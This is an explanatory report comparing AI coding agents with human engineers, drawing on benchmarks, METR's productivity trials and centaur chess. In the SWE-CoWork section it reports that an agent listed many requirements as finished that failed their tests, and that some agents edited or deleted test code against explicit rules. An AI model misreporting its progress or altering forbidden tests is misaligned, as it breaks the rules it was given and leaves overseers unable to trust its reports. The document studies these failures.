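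If each assignment had five or six equally hard parts, and success on one part didn't depend on the others, a 63% pass rate would give a completion rate of about 8%, which matches GPT-6 Astra's actual completion rate. Raising the pass rate to 79% should then have raised the completion rate to about 27%. But the model still completed only 8 of the 101 assignments, so most assignments probably had at least one part that it couldn't get right even with full instructions. In the gift-card example, a complete specification would state the refund rule but might not prevent a rounding error when a customer returns one item out of three.

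### Losing track of requirements

Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible for that part of the work, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason, according to Cornelißen, is that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases in which a colleague asked it to wait. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages and obtained only about 2% of the information its colleagues held.

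Opus 5.5 also failed to build things it had been told about. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved one the agent already knew about. In 49 runs it stopped before finishing the assignment. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests. Some agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of 94 assignments that forbade changes to existing tests.

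SWE-CoWork has no human baseline, so the agents' completion rate of 8% doesn't show that they are worse than people with the same eight-hour limit. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, spread over 60 files. At the pace of the maintainers in METR's 2025 study, writing that much would take almost eight hours, without any time for questions. Engineers new to the project who were 5 to 18 times slower, like METR's contractors, would need between one and three and a half working weeks, so few newcomers would complete an assignment in a day.

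The false reports are a bigger problem. An engineer who runs out of time normally knows which parts are unfinished and can tell the next person. Someone who takes over from Opus 5.5 has to check every requirement it listed as finished, because nearly a third of them aren't. A colleague who made this mistake as often would soon have all their work checked, though nobody has measured how often engineers make it on these assignments.

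Smaller jobs show a similar gap between partial and complete success. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that agents averaged a score of 78.1% on payment integration tasks set by Stripe, but only 29.4% of their runs passed every required check.

### Whether agents can work with colleagues at all

Agents have done much better on a test of general office work. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on a nine-hour workday in each of 56 simulated companies. The agent has nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. New events arrive throughout the day, and the agent depends on colleagues to complete some project steps. It gets credit for a day only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing the rules forbid. Claude Fable 5.2 managed this on 69.6% of days and Gemini 4 Carbon on 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models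 were below 20%.

So the best models can keep track of many obligations for a whole simulated day, at least when the work is routine and a handbook explains the procedures. SWE-CoWork probably didn't test Fable 5.2, which might have done better than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the only models that completed more than one assignment. But ORGWorld doesn't require a model to write 3,000 lines of new code that all has to work.

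The colleagues in both tests are simulated. In SWE-CoWork, the language model GPT-5.6 Terra writes their replies. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar test with 100 tasks, warns that simulated colleagues may be more cooperative or patient than people. A real colleague might be on holiday, misremember a decision or get tired of answering. But real colleagues also sometimes volunteer useful facts or notice a problem in a half-finished feature. An engineer who has been at the company for years already knows much of what the agent has to ask.

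### How code decays as an agent extends it

A program that works can still be hard to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving agents 36 problems, each with three to eight stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new description of what the program should do and has to extend the code it wrote earlier. It keeps its files but not its earlier conversations, so it has to work out the reasons for its own decisions from the code.

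One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. The second stage adds two more programming languages, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into the search has to keep rewriting it. The first stage doesn't require the agent to keep each language's rules separate, but doing so lets it add a new language later without changing the rest of the tool.

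Orlanski and colleagues measure decay in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. A function's complexity is roughly the number of decisions in it (each "if", for example) plus one. Each function then gets a mass:

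mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the total mass of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and four functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have a mass of 4 × 5 = 20 each. Erosion is then 200/280, or 0.71. If the agent split the large function into several simple ones, erosion would fall to zero without changing what the program does.

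Erosion increased during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. On one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240. The agent had repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven settings instead of writing one piece of code that could handle them all.

For a human comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks:

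| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects, average | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| All agents, average | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary instructions | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The last row makes the human advantage look less certain. With better instructions, GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human project and about as concise. However, the share of stages where its code passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and each stage cost about 11% more. The code also started out cleaner with better instructions, but in most cases it still got worse at about the same rate.

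Erosion increased in 53% of the human projects too, but much more slowly, typically by about 0.005 per step compared with 0.026 for agents. The steps may involve different amounts of work, because an agent's step is a whole new feature, while a step in a human project runs from one sampled change to the next. The agents also wrote fairly small programs, in which one long function can account for most of the complexity.

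No agent passed every test on all the stages of any problem, and the highest score was 14.8%, by GPT-5.5. Decay only partly explains these low scores, because the tests from earlier stages still apply later, so a single bug in the second stage can cause every stage after it to fail. When the researchers counted only each stage's new tests, GPT-5.5 passed all of them 28.1% of the time. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last. This could be because the code was getting harder to change, but the programs were also getting larger.

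The comparison shows that human code is usually tidier, but it doesn't show whether people would pass more stages, because nobody has had engineers attempt these problems. The models also date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) tested agents with simulated users who had different habits, and found that agents more often broke working code when users changed their requirements or left them open. This is early evidence from only 11 tasks.

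### A compiler written by sixteen agents

Some of the most impressive long projects have had almost entirely clear requirements. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The copies worked in parallel for about two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, and produced around 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on most of the world's servers, for three kinds of processor.

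At $100 an hour, $20,000 would pay for 200 hours of an engineer's time, or five working weeks. In that time, very few engineers could write a compiler that can build Linux, so the agents probably cost less than almost any individual engineer would have. This comparison leaves out Carlini's own work, which was substantial.

Most of that work went into tests and feedback. The agents didn't have to decide what a C compiler should do, because a published standard defines the language and existing compilers show how to structure the program. They could also check their results against GCC, which has been in development since the 1980s. When all the agents got stuck on the same fault in the Linux build, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and left a random selection to the new compiler. Each agent could then look for a different fault; otherwise, the 16 agents might have achieved little more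 than a single agent.

The compiler fell short of a professional product. It still needed GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. Carlini thought the compiler's own code was reasonable but well below what an expert would write. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Orlanski and colleagues found the same problem in much smaller programs. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, compared the result to a competent textbook implementation and thought some design choices were aimed more at passing the tests than at general use.

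The project therefore shows that a team of agents can do months of human work when someone supplies a precise goal and a reliable way to check progress. Newer models would presumably get further for the same money. The project is weaker evidence about work like building a hospital's booking system, where no standard exists and the staff can't agree on how appointments should work.

### METR's judgement tasks

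In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models' time horizon at up to 27 hours. They also included a few tasks whose answers a program can't check. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to use, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

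Designing an evaluation is similar to part of an engineer's job, since both involve deciding what a system should do and how to tell whether it does. Grading arguments is less similar, though reviewing a colleague's design proposal takes some of the same skill. A clearly written proposal can still be wrong, and the team may not be able to test it until they have spent months building it.

The models have improved at evaluation design. A year ago, METR rated all models "clearly below the bar", but it now rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with staff finding no design useful, unless the bar is lower than the standard METR applies to its own research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, interprets the rating this way and describes the newest results as promising but not usable.

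The human comparison is also incomplete. People scored the designs, but a fair baseline would need people to submit their own for the same blind scoring. Most research ideas fail, even when they come from experts, so how much the result means depends heavily on the number of designs and on how often people succeed. If METR's staff would use only one in five of their colleagues' designs, an equally good model would have all its designs rejected about a third of the time if it submitted five, but only about 1% of the time if it submitted 20.

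There are also very few of these tasks. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and Newsroom America reports that he expects trends to remain hard to establish. Researchers can learn something from a change from "clearly below" to "borderline above", but they can't calculate a doubling time from it.

Other METR tests during the year had similar results. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) later reviewed Claude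 Mythos 5.2 and found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1, but limited that finding to verifiable tasks.

### Training or missing context

One explanation for this pattern is that developers train models mostly on work that a program can check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A test can show within seconds that a function returns the right number, but a bad choice of database may take a year to cause trouble, and even then people may disagree about whether it was the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI progress has recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, as this explanation predicts. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

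The other explanation is that agents have the necessary judgement but lack the context a colleague has. An experienced engineer remembers which customer complained last time, why the team abandoned an earlier design and which manager will object to the new one. The gap between METR's maintainers and contractors shows that context makes a large difference to people too. An agent often starts a job knowing less than those contractors would after a week.

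SWE-CoWork provides some evidence on how much context matters. GPT-6 Astra failed 37% of the tests when it had to find the requirements itself and about 21% when it got all of them at the start, so missing information accounts for slightly less than half of its failed tests. Similarly, Opus 5.5 already knew the requirement in more than half of the failures that the researchers traced. However, supplying all the context did not increase the number of assignments finished.

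The training explanation doesn't fully account for the remaining failures either. Programs check everything in SWE-CoWork, so developers could train models on assignments like these. But the agent couldn't see the tests, so it had to judge for itself whether each requirement was finished. Training on checkable tasks may teach a model to produce code that passes without teaching it to recognise when its code would fail. This would explain why Opus 5.5 was so often wrong about what it had finished. Long assignments may also give an agent more opportunities to forget something, in which case better notes and a larger memory might solve much of the problem.

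A lack of inside knowledge could explain why the models' evaluation designs were no use in one of METR's two judgement tasks, since a good evaluation has to suit METR's research. The other task involves philosophical arguments, where most of what a grader needs is in the text and private information matters little. The models' weakness on that task is better evidence of a real gap in judgement, though it is weak evidence about software work.

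Three experiments would help to separate the explanations:

| Experiment | If training is the main cause | If missing context is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Give an agent all of a team's records before it makes a design decision | Experts still prefer the team's own designs | The agent's designs become about as good |
| Give the agent's instructions to skilled engineers who are new to the company | The engineers do much better than the agent | The engineers do about as badly as the agent |
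| Train a model on experts' ratings of designs, without giving it more information about each project | Its designs improve on new projects | Its designs hardly improve |

The reviewers in each case would have to judge the designs without knowing who made them. They might also have to wait, because some early choices cause problems only after a year of changes. A shorter test could use old projects whose later history the reviewers know but the agent and the engineers don't.

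If the models fail mainly because they lack context, a team can fix much of the problem now by writing down its decisions and giving agents access to them. If they fail mainly because of their training, better records won't help much, and the team's engineers should keep making the design decisions until the models improve. METR could run the second experiment fairly easily by asking outside researchers to design evaluations from the instructions it gave the models. If its staff rejected all of those as well, the models probably failed because METR's needs are hard for any outsider to meet.

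## Engineers working with AI

An engineer who works with an agent can supply the context it lacks and catch some of its mistakes. But this takes time, and an expert may finish sooner alone. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. A second trial suggested that AI had begun to save time, but by then many programmers were so reluctant to work without it that METR couldn't measure how much.

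### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

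One bug was in a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip meant the developer couldn't use AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

Tasks took 19% longer on average with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they forecast 76 minutes with it and later estimated 80. At the measured slowdown, it would take 119 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning were even less accurate, forecasting 61 and 62 minutes.

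The developers defined every task before the coin flip, so AI couldn't improve the result by producing more code or splitting one job into several. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure is adjusted for this difference.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Screen recordings show that developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output, checking it and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

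Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The trial was too small to test each cause properly, but familiarity with the code fits the data well, because AI slowed developers down more on the issues they knew better.

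A simple calculation shows why familiarity matters. Suppose an engineer spends c minutes describing a task to an AI and checking the result, which is usable with probability p. If it isn't usable, the engineer does the task by hand in T minutes. The expected time is

c + (1 − p)T

so AI saves time only if pT is greater than c. With c = 20 and p = 0.3, a maintainer who could do the task in 60 minutes would take 62 with AI. A newcomer who needed 300 minutes would take 230, even though the AI is no better. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI gave programmers a 56% speed-up on a very basic web server, a task where nobody had years of experience with the code.

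The developers could have avoided the slowdown by using AI only where it helped, but in the recordings they used it on about 84% of the tasks where they had the choice. Someone who thinks p is 0.6 when it is 0.3 will use AI on many tasks they could finish faster alone. Some developers also found working with AI less tiring, which might be worth a few extra minutes.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

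METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them newer and smaller than those in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
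|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither group's result rules out AI having no effect. But METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest, because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI helped most.

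Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, in case it was randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another did none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

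If developers leave even a few tasks out of a trial, the trial can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tests how much selection might matter in METR's data. It starts from an overall speed-up of about 6% and adjusts for the missing tasks and developers, using values chosen to favour AI. This raises the estimate to about 20%, still well below the very high speed-ups that some of METR's developers reported.

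METR also had trouble measuring time. Suppose an agent works on one task for an hour while the developer spends 15 minutes instructing and checking it and 45 minutes on something else. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, the measured time saving is either zero or 75%, depending on whether the developer records 60 minutes or 15. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable because of both this problem and the selection problem.

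### Speed, output and value

The developer might also never have done the 20-hour task without AI. If it was worth only five hours of their time, doing it in two gained them three hours, not 18. METR (2026) notes that some developers took on different kinds of tasks once they had agents, so the time saved on a task may not match the value gained.

A survey METR (2026) published in May therefore asked separately about speed and the value of what people produced. METR regards surveys as cheap but flawed, since people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In the first trial, for example, the developers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done the work.

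Counting output avoids relying on memory but doesn't measure value either. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a note on METR's site, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain depends heavily on how important code is to their work. In one common economic formula, multiplying the code by eight multiplies the value produced by 8^s, where s measures code's importance relative to everything else. Researchers produce twice as much value if s is one-third, but only 23% more if s is 0.1.

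Some of the time a programmer saves may also become work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data have no control group, so they can't show that AI caused the extra bugs. But a trial that times only the person writing the code would miss any added review time, bugs or incidents.

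### A fixed task for everyone

One alternative METR listed in February was to give everyone the same task. It did this in its pilot of 30 November 2026, in which people used either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to speed up a fine-tuning script. Everyone could use AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse or to hold back a task.

The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, making it 1.8 times as fast, but its scripts may have been only slightly better at that point. Gains on optimisation tasks tend to shrink as the work goes on. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in the first 4.4 hours, and then to 18 by the end of the eighth. If the Fable 5 group reached 18 minutes after 4.4 hours, it would be 1.8 times as fast, even though its script's running time was only 10% shorter than the other group's at that point. The speed-up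 could also differ at another stage of the task.

Even if the participants only started the agent and waited, the difference between the models could produce the same ratio. Measuring what the people added would require running each model without a person, on the same script and with the same computing budget. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies.

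### Why speed-ups don't measure relative skill

An AI can make an engineer much faster without being able to do the engineer's job. If it instantly does the routine half of every task but can't do the other half, the engineer works twice as fast, even though the AI can't finish any task alone.

An engineer can be slower with AI even when the AI is no worse than the engineer at the task. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to write a perfect solution to a task that would take an engineer an hour. If the engineer doesn't trust the solution and spends 70 minutes checking it, the task takes 80 minutes, which is 20 minutes longer than it would have taken without AI.

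The first trial therefore can't show how Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with the developers. METR's separate test of the model working alone is much better evidence, and none of the changes METR reviewed in that test was ready to merge. Current models are far better, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's work. Any of those models might still save Epoch's staff a lot of time.

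### Human and engine teams in chess

Chess players began working with engines soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* describes a six-game match in León in June 1998 between Kasparov and Veselin Topalov, each with a PC running chess software. Kasparov explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the aim was to combine the best of human and machine play. Players later called a team of human and computer a centaur. In freestyle tournaments, which began in 2004, teams could use any engines and ask anyone for advice.

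Chess players using engines probably played better than the engines of the time did alone. Arno Nickel's engine-assisted correspondence games against the chess engine Hydra are a rare direct test. He won two and drew one, but three games are very few, and he had months to play them.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* has much more data but a less direct measure. It uses a later engine, Stockfish 4, to check the moves from eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 and from games engines played alone in the same years. Each side had about 850 performances. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choices most often, but they did slightly worse than the engines when the study ranked performances by average error size.

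Both results can be true because a player can choose the best move more often and still make larger mistakes on the other moves. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 62 moves out of 100 and loses 0.15 of a pawn on each of the others, while an engine matches it on 57 and loses 0.12. The team loses 5.7 pawns in total and the engine about 5.2. Freestyle teams also tended to steer games into positions with fewer reasonable moves, where matching Stockfish is easier.

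The eight large tournaments ended in 2008, so it is uncertain when people stopped being useful. The writer Gwern thinks they helped for barely a decade. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that in correspondence chess the engine still doesn't do all the work, because people and engines research openings together. But ChessBase was promoting a database of correspondence games at the time, and a person can do useful research even if the team is no stronger than the best engine alone.

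The advantage could fade without people getting any worse. Suppose an engine chooses a bad move with probability e. Its human partner corrects a share d of the bad moves, but also replaces a share f of the good ones with something worse. If all mistakes cost the same, the person's net contribution per move is

ed − (1 − e)f

A person who corrects half of an engine's mistakes (d = 0.5) and wrongly overrules 2% of its good moves (f = 0.02) prevents, on balance, about three mistakes per 100 moves if the engine errs on 10% of moves. If the engine errs on only 2%, the same person adds about one mistake. The person breaks even when the engine's error rate is about 4%. Below that rate, the person should overrule the engine less often, and should eventually stop overruling it as it improves further.

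On long programming assignments, agents seem to be far above that rate. In SWE-CoWork, 31% of the requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as finished failed their tests. Even an engineer who fixed only half of the bad work (d = 0.5) and spoiled a tenth of the good (f = 0.1) would repair about 15 requirements in every 100 and break about seven. Checking also takes the engineer's time, so it may not always be worthwhile.

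Gwern expected people to become a liability in other fields as well. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports his prediction that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years. The commenter norswap replied that games with limited options and full information are a poor guide to other human work. Software supports this objection. A chess engine has the full position, but a coding agent may not have been told that a customer has changed their mind. A person with that information can improve the result even if the agent is the better programmer. But if the agent can read the company's messages and ask the customer directly, this advantage shrinks too.

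### A three-way test for programming

An equivalent test in programming would randomly assign the same tasks to engineers without AI, agents alone, and engineers with agents. Maintainers would grade all the results without knowing who produced them. The agents working alone would need the same amount of computation as those working with engineers, since otherwise a team might win only because it could make more attempts. Testers would also have to repeat the comparison with several time limits, and with both engineers who know the code and newcomers. If the teams did no better than the agents alone, the engineers would be adding nothing on those tasks, even if they felt they were working faster.

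Such a test would be expensive but feasible. METR's first trial used 246 two-hour tasks in two groups, and its confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide. Halving that width would take about four times as many tasks, or nearly 500 per group. At $150 an hour, wages for the two groups that include people would come to about $300,000, not counting computation and review. A trial at several time budgets would cost much more.

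Two earlier tests covered part of this comparison. One of them, RE-Bench, compared agents working alone with people who had some AI help. The people had a large lead at 32 hours, as one would expect if teams of humans and AI have a lasting advantage on long tasks. But the agents were from 2024 and much weaker than today's, and RE-Bench had no group of people working without AI, so it can't show whether the models helped.

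In a more recent comparison, on Anthropic's hiring test, Claude Opus 4.5 with enough test-time compute beat the best two-hour human score, which came from an engineer working with Claude 4. The engineer had an older model, so the test doesn't show whether the same person working with Opus 4.5 would have beaten Opus 4.5 alone.
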